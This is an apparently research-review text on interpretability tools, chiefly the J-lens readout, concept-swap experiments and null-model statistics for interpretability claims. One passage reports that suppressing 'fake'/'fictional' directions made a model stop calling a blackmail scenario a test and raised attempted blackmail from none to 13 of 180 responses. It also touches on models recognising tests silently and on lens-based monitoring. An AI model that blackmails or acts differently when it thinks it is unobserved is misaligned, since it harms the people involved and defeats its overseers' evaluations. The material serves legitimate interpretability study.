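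The list experiment tested how closely the readout tracks the text. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers recorded which of them were among the top 25 lens words at each comma. As a control, they also tracked words that never appeared in the prompt. In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, regardless of the list's length. In lists from a single category, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including those the model had not yet reached. After "shark" alone, the readout already contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Finding "whale" there would show only that the list concerned something like sea animals, not that the model had read the word. When a list of animals switched to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single item, which could not happen if the lens returned the same words for every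 prompt.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word can vary with the prompt in all the right ways and still play no part in the model's answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They calculate how much of each vector the activation contains, giving two coordinates c. Then they exchange the two numbers, which gives σ(c), and write the result back:

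h_new = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Neither word appears in the prompt or the answer, so the lens was not just repeating the text. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, exchanging the intermediate for a random alternative from the same category made the corresponding new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

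In the France-to-China experiment, the researchers applied the same exchange to prompts asking for France's capital, main language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. A push towards one fixed word could not produce three different correct answers, so a lens vector is unlikely to work that way.

The exchanges succeeded less often in wider tests. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 exchanges put the right new answer first, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, 42 of 48 exchanges succeeded for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector before the edit. The readout therefore gives some indication of whether the lens has found the representation that the model uses, which it often had not for small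 numbers.

*MicroLens* (2026) reports similar results for Gemma 3 4B, using questions about countries and their capitals. In middle layers, swapping countries along J-lens directions worked, while logit-lens swaps succeeded on only 2% and 16% of pairs, and random edits of the same size on at most 1%. The logit lens did better when the aim was only to make the model say a different capital. Adding the logit-lens direction worked for 90% of items from layer 7 onwards, and adding the J-lens direction only from layer 28. This suggests that a J-lens direction in the middle layers provides information for later layers to use more than it directly determines the next word.

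### How little of a concept lies in J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Without the limits on the number of vectors and their weights, lens vectors could be combined to produce almost any activation, because there are more words in the vocabulary than numbers in an activation. With these limits, J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance of activations beyond what random vectors would explain.

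To test whether this small part matters, they split each of their concept vectors into a J-space component, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically contained only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. They asked a model to think of, say, a sport, then tried to swap its choice for another sport using each part in turn. A swap succeeded if the new sport reached the model's top five outputs.

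| Direction used for the exchange | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on J-space. It fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values to stop later layers from writing the concept back in.

Two features of the design make the contrast look larger than it might be in normal operation. First, the researchers rescaled every edit to the same size, although a component with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length. So the figures compare how effective the directions are at equal size, not how much each contributes at its natural strength. Second, the J-lens is built from effects on a model's output, so its directions ought to be good at changing it.

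A test on two-step questions avoids part of the second problem, because the edited concept is never the answer. The J-space component of a probe for the intermediate concept changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the rest of the probe changed it in 28%. With the J-space coordinates held fixed, the second figure fell to 6%. The gap is smaller than in the naming task but still substantial.

Exchanging the J-space part of an activation does not affect the outcome in every task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model accepted an item, which was 46.7% of the time at baseline. Exchanging only the J-space part left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, while exchanging only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did exchanging the whole activation. These results held whether the J-space part used 5 lens vectors or 200. Changing the words the lens showed at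 that position, such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", had almost no effect on the model's decision, even though they might look like part of a decision to reject the item.

### When an average Jacobian is the best linear readout

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ask what an averaged Jacobian approximates. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector, over the current and later positions, that follows from activation h. Among all straight-line predictions of f(h), the one with the smallest squared error is

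E[f(h)] + W·(h − μ), where W = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

W is an ordinary regression slope. It describes how final vectors vary together with activations across a body of text, and calculating it requires no derivatives. The J-lens averages derivatives instead, and integration by parts connects the two. If p(h) is the probability density of activations, and f grows slowly enough, then

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) · s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) is the gradient of log p(h)

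If activations are Gaussian, s(h) = −Cov(h)⁻¹ · (h − μ). Substituting this into the equation gives E[∂f/∂h] = W, so the averaged Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear prediction.

Whether a function's average slope equals its regression slope can depend on the distribution of its inputs. For example, let f(h) = h³ for a single number h, so the slope at h is 3h². If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If h can only be −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the regression line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

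The best prediction also contains a constant, E[f(h)]. The J-lens replaces this with J·μ, the readout of the average activation. So even in the ideal case, the theory supports only the part of the readout that changes with the prompt. It gives no reason to trust a word that ranks highly because of J·μ.

Real models depart from the ideal because their later layers are not linear and their activations are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the output. This may explain why readouts in early layers are largely uninterpretable, although they describe the work as still in progress. They also found that a small minority of position pairs dominates the average. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, a known intermediate concept reached the top ten words in an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7.

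This theory is in some tension with the tuned lens comparison. If the averaged Jacobian were close to a regression slope, the J-lens might be expected to jump to the answer, as regression-like lenses do. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives an intuitive reason why it does not. Regression estimates what the model will probably represent at the end, given that it now represents basketball, so it picks up everything that tends to follow from basketball. The Jacobian measures what would change if the model represented basketball very slightly more, which leaves less room for such associations. On this account, the J-lens works partly because it differs from the regression slope. The comparison does not settle how closely the Gaussian result applies, however, because the lenses also have different targets, which are the next token for the tuned lens and all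 later positions for the J-lens.

### Nanda's review and replication

Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. He mainly asked whether simpler explanations could account for the results. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might never represent France as an intermediate step. It might combine a general representation of Frenchness with the need for a capital city and produce "Paris" directly. Or the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so that exchanging one partly exchanges the other.

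Both explanations predict that editing the answer should work about as well as editing the intermediate at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that editing the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda takes this as strong evidence against both explanations, though in his replication the two edits worked about equally well on some prompts. The result therefore supports a genuine intermediate step in general but does not guarantee one on any particular prompt.

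He found the arithmetic results especially convincing. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at progressively later layers of Opus 4.5. Anthropic's researchers also built vectors for these values without the lens, by subtracting average activations. Adding the vectors changed the answer around layer 71 for the first value, layer 79 for the second and the last few layers for the third, in line with the readouts. An artefact of the lens would be unlikely to appear at the same depths in a method that does not use the lens.

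Nanda was less persuaded by experiments in which the model wrote a long response after the edit. In one, removing lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" made Sonnet 4.5 less likely to describe a blackmail scenario as a test. The rate fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 responses to 13. The edit may have removed a belief that the scenario was a test, or it may only have made the model less likely to write those words, and their absence changed the rest of the response.

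Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the findings. In Anthropic's own tests, ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses, and Nanda considers even one prompt respectable. This slightly weakens the argument that averaging across prompts isolates a general disposition, although a single prompt already averages over many positions. The lens may also work less well on some models. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that it performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and raises the question of how much of its output word frequency explains.

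The Qwen replication also found a readout that is hard to classify as generic or specific. Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or the start of a poem. They became much less common when the researchers added words that made the genre clear, and steering against them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. But they also appeared in ordinary chat, often at line breaks, and in Wikipedia text they were strongest at paragraph breaks. They may mark a real state of uncertainty that many prompts share. To show that they reflect ambiguity in a given prompt, a researcher would have to compare that prompt with unambiguous text that has the same punctuation.

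Nanda concludes that the lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He was impressed that it showed "injection" and "fraud" while a model read fabricated search results, an explanation he would not have thought of himself. But he expects false positives, because many concepts do not match single tokens, and an average Jacobian finds only noisy directions for those that do. If the lens suggested that a model recognised a test without saying so, he would raise his estimate of that possibility by "a moderate amount".

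## The view that a finding needs a stated comparison

On the third view, researchers should measure how often a finding would appear if the claim it supports were false, and report that frequency alongside the finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the fullest case for this. It treats an explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data. Like the measured effect of a drug, such an estimate means little without a margin of error and a control group.

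### The dead salmon

The title refers to a 2009 brain-scan experiment by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reported in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then used a standard analysis to test each voxel, a small volume of the scan, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods.

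The threshold was p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests. Bennett and colleagues found an active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan contains 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass this threshold by chance. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no activity in the salmon, even when they allowed an error rate of 25% instead of the usual 5%. Every major analysis package already offered such corrections, but about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had not used them.

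In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is a case where a full analysis produces an explanation of a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. In the paper's simplest example, some components of a randomly initialised BERT's activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests should remove that result, but it would not remove a finding that is far better than chance and no better than one from a random network. To catch that, the researcher needs to compare the finding with results from a random network.

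### The test

The researcher first chooses a statistic T that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy. The next step is to build B null models, apply the same method to each, and record T every time. Then

p = (1 + number of null values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose there are B = 99 null models and four of them score at least as high as the real one. Then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. If the real model were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would be in the top five 5% of the time.

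The added 1 counts the real model as one of the 100. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that if researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each and leave out the 1, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. Those 30 will remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

With B null models, the smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 19 null models to reach 0.05. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a chosen direction with the effects of deleting 500 random ones, so its p-values can be as low as about 0.002.

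### What each null model removes

The formula for a p-value is the same for any null model, but the meaning of a small p-value depends on what the null model lacks. A small p-value is evidence against one rival explanation and may not be evidence against others.

| Null | What it destroys | What it keeps | Rival explanation it rules out if the finding beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight randomisation | Everything learned in training | Architecture, input text, method | Any network of this shape would give this result on this text |
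| Partial reinitialisation | What the chosen layers learned | The other layers, often including the embeddings | The information was there without the chosen layers' training |
| Rotated representations | Which way activations point | Their lengths, and the distances and angles between them | Only the arrangement of activations relative to each other matters |
| Early checkpoint | What the model learned later | What it had learned by then | The result reflects something learned early, such as which words are common |
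| Shuffled labels | The link between labels and inputs | The trained model, its activations, the number of each label | The method can fit any labels this well |
| Random directions | The choice of direction | The model and the prompts | Any direction would do as well |
| Unrelated prompts | What the prompt says | The model and the tool | The readout is the same for any prompt |

Randomising all of a model's weights shows how much of a score comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, both on BERT and on 100 copies with randomised weights. Probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the trained model beat those on the copies only at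 the middle layers.

The comparison shows that accuracy above guessing was not evidence of learning in this experiment. It does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Random layers still pass along words that signal sentiment, such as "awful", and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

Reinitialising only part of a model can show which part the information comes from. In a third experiment, the paper predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null models had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones, so they had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contain. Randomising the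 embeddings too would have shown that training mattered, but not whether the layers had added anything.

The researcher rotates a representation by multiplying every activation by the same random rotation matrix. In the earlier toy example, the spider prompt had activation (10, 3) and the piano prompt (10, −3). A quarter turn changes these to (−3, 10) and (3, 10). They are still 6 units apart, but the word directions have not moved, so "spider" now ranks first for both prompts. This null therefore suits claims about particular words or neurons, but it is useless for most linear probes, because a probe trained on the rotated activations can learn a rotated direction and get the same score.

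An early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, is a more demanding comparison than random weights because it already reflects some of the statistics of the training text. How demanding it is depends on when the copy was saved, and a late one may already have the ability under study.

Shuffling labels reveals when a method is flexible enough to find a pattern in anything. It doesn't change the trained model, so it cannot show whether an untrained network would do as well. The shuffle also has to preserve any grouping in the data. One experiment in *Readable, Faithful, Used* has 12 pairs of demographic groups with 20 questions each. Answers within a pair resemble each other, so the paper randomises whole pairs instead of treating the 240 answers as independent.

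Random directions can look meaningful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators read the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction and looked for a common pattern. They found one for 80% of 25 single coordinates of the activation and for 82% of 33 random directions. They found one in only 14% of 29 sets of randomly picked sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that strongly activate almost any direction tend to have something in common, so a convincing description does not show that the chosen direction is special.

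Comparing the original prompt with unrelated prompts is the most direct test of whether a finding is prompt-specific. But unrelated prompts may differ from the original in length and format as well as meaning, so a prompt that differs only in the relevant fact is often a better comparison.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used such a prompt to study how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. With this sentence, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. To test whether the explanation still drew on the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This moved the output by 0.194. Copying activations from a prompt in which the expert endorsed a different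 option moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert endorsed.

### Nulls that are too easy or too hard to beat

A random vector is a weak comparison if real activations vary along only a few directions. Suppose activations have 1,000 numbers but nearly all their variation lies along 10 directions. On average, a random vector has only 1% of its squared length along those 10, so a random edit of length 1 moves the activation by only about 0.1 in the directions where it normally varies. If the other directions have little effect on the model's output, nearly any direction taken from real data will have a larger effect than a random one.

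This seems to have misled researchers who studied the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Replacing an activation in GPT-2 with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a uniformly random direction, so the reconstruction errors looked pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison but replaced the random direction with the difference between two artificial activations. These had the same covariance as real activations, meaning that their numbers vary together in the same way. Most of the discrepancy disappeared, although the result depended on the layer.

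They also found a fault in an earlier baseline that matched the covariance. It moved each activation towards a random one, which subtracted part of the original activation. That subtraction alone changes the output a lot, so the baseline was harder to beat than it should have been.

Matching the covariance may still be too lenient if the researcher found the direction by fitting it to data. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that tracked which option the expert had endorsed, with an R² of about 0.95 on held-out questions. Erasing them affected the explanation more than erasing covariance-matched random directions did, in all three runs. But directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect. Most of it therefore came from the fitting procedure and not from the option's identity. (The shuffling also changed which pairs of options the fit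 compared, so this null was not perfectly matched either.)

Researchers also need to check the size of the edits. Erasing a direction removes the activation's whole component along it, so two vectors of equal length can produce very different edits. Of the four models Eftekharizadeh tested, only one met all the criteria, and only for a related edit that replaced the component instead of erasing it. In that test, the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled-label directions and twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones, so their size could explain their larger effect.

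A null can also be too lenient if it ignores where heads sit in the model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) that matter most for lying with those that matter most for sycophancy. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. If the important heads for any task tend to sit in the same few layers, two unrelated tasks would share more heads than two random draws from the whole model. The paper therefore uses a null that shuffles heads only within their own layer, and the overlap remained significant in all eight models tested.

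At the other extreme, a null may still contain the effect. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits, which are small sets of connections that researchers believe carry out a particular task. One of their tests checks whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than random circuits do. If the random circuits are large, some will include the whole candidate circuit and should do about as well. If 30% of them include it, even a perfect candidate should beat only about 70%, and would fail a test that required 90%. Shi and colleagues suggest lowering the requirement to match.

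The same problem can arise when researchers remove a circuit to see what breaks. Shi and colleagues tested a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation this way. Removing it did more damage than removing random connections from outside the circuit, but no more than removing an equally large random sample from the whole model, which could include some of the circuit's own connections. The result supports the claim that the circuit matters more than the rest of the model, but not that removing it is worse than removing any set of connections of that size.

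### Searching over layers and positions

A J-lens readout has one word list for every layer and position. With 25 layers and 200 positions, that is 5,000 lists, or cells. Suppose an irrelevant word has a 0.1% chance of appearing near the top of any one of them. On average it will appear in 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 cells. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one appearance is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993

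A researcher who searches the whole grid for "fake" will therefore almost certainly find it, even if it appears only by chance. Searching for any of several related words makes a match even more likely.

Real cells are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. If they came in blocks of ten identical cells, there would be 500 independent chances, and the probability of at least one appearance would fall to about 0.39. The average would still be five, because each block containing the word would add ten appearances. A single coincidence can therefore fill a cluster of neighbouring cells and look like repeated confirmation.

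The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001. A researcher would need at least 99,999 null runs to get a p-value that small with the formula above. The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when cells are correlated.

Comparing maxima avoids both problems. The researcher scores every cell in each null run, keeps only the highest score, and computes the p-value by comparing the real grid's highest score with these maxima. Suppose the word's highest score on the real grid is 5.2, and the researcher runs 99 unrelated prompts of the same length. If the word's highest score reaches 5.2 on four of them, p = 0.05 for the whole search. Each null grid has as many chances for a coincidence as the real one, and its neighbouring cells are correlated in the same way. The scores first need a common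 scale, such as standard deviations above the word's usual score at that layer. Otherwise, most of the maxima will come from the layer with the widest spread.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can change a conclusion. The hypothesis is that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. Studies often support it by reporting the most similar pair of layers in two models. But two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. In simulations with noise, the best match improved as the number of layers grew. Correcting each pair's score for chance separately did not fully solve this problem, but comparing the highest score with the highest scores expected by chance did.

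Gröger and colleagues then applied the correction to real models, along with a second correction for the length of their activation vectors. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of whether items have the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. This removed much of the evidence for the form of the hypothesis based on overall similarity, but not for the form based on nearest neighbours.

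A finding can pass this test and still look larger than it is. *Readable, Faithful, Used* searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose distances between demographic groups best matched differences in their survey answers. In the top 5% of runs with shuffled group labels, the best head's correlation reached 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. With the real labels, the best correlation was significantly higher for all six types. But when the paper chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another, the correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for race and religion.

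The search may also include choices made in the analysis. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the overlap between two rankings of attention heads. When each null run also used the best of three scores and three cut-offs, the p-value rose to 0.0133, which is about ten times as large but still significant.

### Objections and replies

A statistically significant effect can be very small. One edit in Eftekharizadeh's experiments on Qwen3-8B had an effect whose confidence interval excluded zero, but the effect was only about 0.01% as large as that of changing the expert's opinion in the prompt. A result many standard deviations above the null can also be small. In the place-name experiment, the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the improvement as slight.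 The random networks all had nearly the same score, so even a small difference from them was many standard deviations.

The reply is to report the size of the effect alongside the p-value. Gröger and colleagues measure how far a score has risen from the null threshold towards its maximum:

(observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

With an observed score of 0.6, a threshold of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, this gives 0.33. Eftekharizadeh instead reports the share of the effect that the null reproduces, and requires the upper end of that share's confidence interval to be below half.

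Another objection is that beating a network with random weights is too easy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that this is "a low bar", which is partly why it recommends more specific nulls. But several incompatible explanations may all beat even a well-chosen null. In the paper's small example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. A researcher has to intervene to tell them apart from the full mechanism. For example, setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

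Something similar happens in real models. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed one model's behaviour on one task in about 7,500 defensible ways. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that many early-layer components were responsible. The second most common, reached in 28%, was that a few late-layer components were responsible. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

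Strict testing could also stifle exploration. Someone browsing lens readouts for ideas cannot state every comparison in advance, and a tool may be well worth using even if only two of the ten hypotheses it suggests are right. The paper accepts this and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Bennett and colleagues make a similar exception for researchers who choose a brain region using a loose threshold on half of the data and then test it on the other half.

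The exemption ends when a researcher presents the idea as a finding. Eftekharizadeh found that erasing the fitted directions in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On fresh data the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

Limited compute is a weaker excuse for skipping the test. Shuffling labels or rotating stored activations doesn't require retraining the language model, and 20 null runs are enough for p < 0.05 if none matches the real result. The test takes more compute when the method needs long training, as with a sparse autoencoder that must be retrained on every randomised network.

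## How much of a word-list readout is fixed before the prompt is read

Everything in a J-lens readout except the activation is settled before the model reads the prompt. Written out for one word, the score is

score = w · [g × (J·h) / size + b]

Here h is the activation, J is the averaged Jacobian and w is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. The model's final normalisation divides J·h by its size, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain g and, in some models, adds a learned constant b. J, w, g and b are fixed before the prompt is read, and any of them can push particular words up the list on every prompt.

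### The head start for common words

The constant b adds w · b to a word's score, and this amount is the same for every prompt and layer. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that b makes frequent words more likely and rare words less likely in BERT and GPT-2. Shrinking b by a suitable amount made the models' text more diverse but no less fluent, so b contains much of their information about word frequency.

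Soon after the J-lens came out, a commenter reported that in GPT-2 this offset correlates with the logarithm of word frequency at about 0.67. The person who ran the failed GPT-2 replication measured the correlation again on a sample of 300,000 tokens and got 0.656. Squaring that gives 0.43, so log frequency accounts for about 43% of the word-to-word variation in the offset. The share of a readout that comes from word frequency also depends on how large the offset is compared with the rest of the score, so the 43% figure doesn't measure that share.

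In GPT-2's early layers, a large part of the readout is fixed before the prompt is read. The replication scored each lens by the rank it gave the word the model was about to predict. At the first layer, subtracting the fixed offset moved that word from a median rank of 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would put the word at around 25,000, so the J-lens looked much better than random with the offset but was worse than random without it. Both lenses add the same offset, and removing it did not change which lens scored better at any of the 11 layers tested.

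The published figures for how many concepts Claude's J-space holds come from writing an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors, which don't depend on b. The commenter's further suggestion that these figures are too high for the same reason therefore doesn't follow. The evidence was also from GPT-2 small, and part of the pattern did not appear in GPT-2 large.

Many newer models have no such constant. Qwen and Gemma, for example, use a normalisation that rescales the vector without adding anything. But *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds a word-frequency signal along a single direction in the unembedding matrix. A word's score then includes a frequency term whose size depends on how far the activation lies along that direction, which can vary between prompts. Subtracting one fixed list of scores removes the offset completely in GPT-2, but removes only the average effect in a model that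 uses a direction instead of a constant.

Common words in an early-layer readout can also accurately reflect the model's activations. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common words dominate the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers. To test whether the lens's training caused this, the researchers retrained it with updates for the most frequent token reduced by a factor of 1,000. That token still appeared overwhelmingly often, so they attribute the common words to the early activations. If an activation contains little information about what comes next, a common word is the best guess. The readout is then accurate but still generic, because the same guess would be best on many other prompts.

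### Outlier dimensions and the GPT-2 replication

A few coordinates of a transformer's activations have extreme values on most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studied these outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and traced them to a default of predicting frequent words. The other coordinates can together outweigh them when a rarer word fits the context. Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, which have some outliers of their own.

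Outlier dimensions produced a misleading success in the GPT-2 replication. Keeping only the largest 1% of J's entries and setting the rest to zero made the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, after losing at all 11 before the change. But across 60 test prompts, only nine different words ranked first, all of them filler. The surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions.

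The scoring method gives credit to readouts that are fixed before the prompt is read. For example, a list that always ranks the vocabulary by frequency gets a median rank of 50 or better if half of the right answers are among the 50 most common tokens.

The replication's score of 0 out of 11 is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it appears. The lens isn't meant to predict the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found it the worst of three lenses at this on Claude. The replication tested only two small GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens was first fitted on 30 texts, though refitting it on 150 changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where activations are often extreme, improved its average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

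A second test is harder to dismiss because it covered words one to five positions ahead, and the J-lens is built from effects on later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did 8 to 9 nats worse at every distance, so it gave the actual words a probability thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 nats at one position ahead and 7.3 at five. Neither test covered unstated intermediate concepts, such as "spider" in the question about legs, so the lens's central claim remains untested on these models.

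A separate engineering analysis, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, also found the logit lens ahead on GPT-2 medium and suggests a reason. The strongest channels in J amplify activations about ten times as much as the direct path through the residual stream does, and they give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved next-word prediction at every layer. This is partly true by construction, since

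(J + λI) · h = J·h + λh

and a large enough λ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. On a test that the logit lens wins, moving towards it should help. Only at layer 12 did the mixture beat the logit lens, by 0.294 to 0.275, which is some evidence that J contributes something useful there. The analysis covers one small model and in places only 32 samples.

Ostrow and colleagues give a formula that explains how a strong channel can affect every word at once. Any matrix can be split into channels, each with an input direction v, a strength σ and an output direction u. Before normalisation, a word's J-lens score is the sum over channels of

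σ · (v · h) · (u · w)

Only the last factor depends on the word. If one channel is ten times as strong as the rest, and activations always have a large component along its input direction, it adds a large term to every word's score, and that term barely changes between prompts. The words at the top of the list will then mostly be those with a large last factor for this channel, whatever the prompt.

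### Words that recur whatever the topic

In the extreme case where J has a single channel, each word's score is a fixed number for that word multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt and is the same for all words, so only two rankings are possible, a list and its reverse. J-lens vectors come closer to this in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that they occupy only a few dimensions in the first third of the network, where the readouts are also noisy.

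This might explain some of what users have seen in a public demo of the lens. Several users posted readouts from Qwen models containing words with no apparent connection to the text, some of them sexual. One wrote that these words appeared mainly in early layers and seemed not to depend on the topic or the position. The same user guessed that the lens might be mapping vague early activations onto the words training had suppressed most, and noted that a Gemma model did not show the same thing. These reports are anecdotes, without counts or a comparison set, and nobody has tested the guess.

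Gurnee and colleagues describe a better documented case from a related tool. Their template lens has one vector for each of about 12,700 words, including words that span several tokens. To build a vector, they average the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, subtract the average for all the other words, and correct for how activations usually vary. A small set of words still appeared near the top for a large fraction of transcripts in which they were irrelevant. The researchers deleted those words from the vocabulary, a fix they call effective but unprincipled. A deleted word cannot appear even when it would be right. The irrelevant words may have kept appearing because the researchers centred the word vectors but not the activations they read, so the average activation could still favour some words in every transcript.

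The softmax can also make an irrelevant word look important. To save computation, a monitoring system might score only a short list of words, such as words about violence. *Anthropic's J-Lens* points out that the softmax spreads a total probability of 1 over the listed words, even if the user has only asked about the weather in London. If the list has two words with scores of −8 and −9, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the same as it would for scores of 9 and 8. The raw scores show whether the higher-scoring word is strongly present or only less absent than the other.

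### How the choice of norm created structure in Gemma

Researchers also study J directly, without any prompt, to see how a model's layers are organised. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens matrices of different layers and found that similar layers form an early block, a long middle block they call the workspace, and a short final block. An exploratory, unfinished analysis of Gemma 4 31B initially found similar blocks, but part of the pattern turned out to come from how the analysis measured size.

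The analysis ranked directions by how far they moved the final activation, measured by Euclidean length. A handful of directions seemed to account for almost all of the change. But Gemma's final normalisation has very uneven gains and shrinks some coordinates about 30 times as much as others. Suppose one direction changes the final activation by (30, 0) and another by (0, 2), and the gains are 1/30 and 1. Before the gains are applied, the first change is 15 times as large as the second. Afterwards, the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is twice as large as the first. Steering the model along the apparently dominant directions had very little effect.

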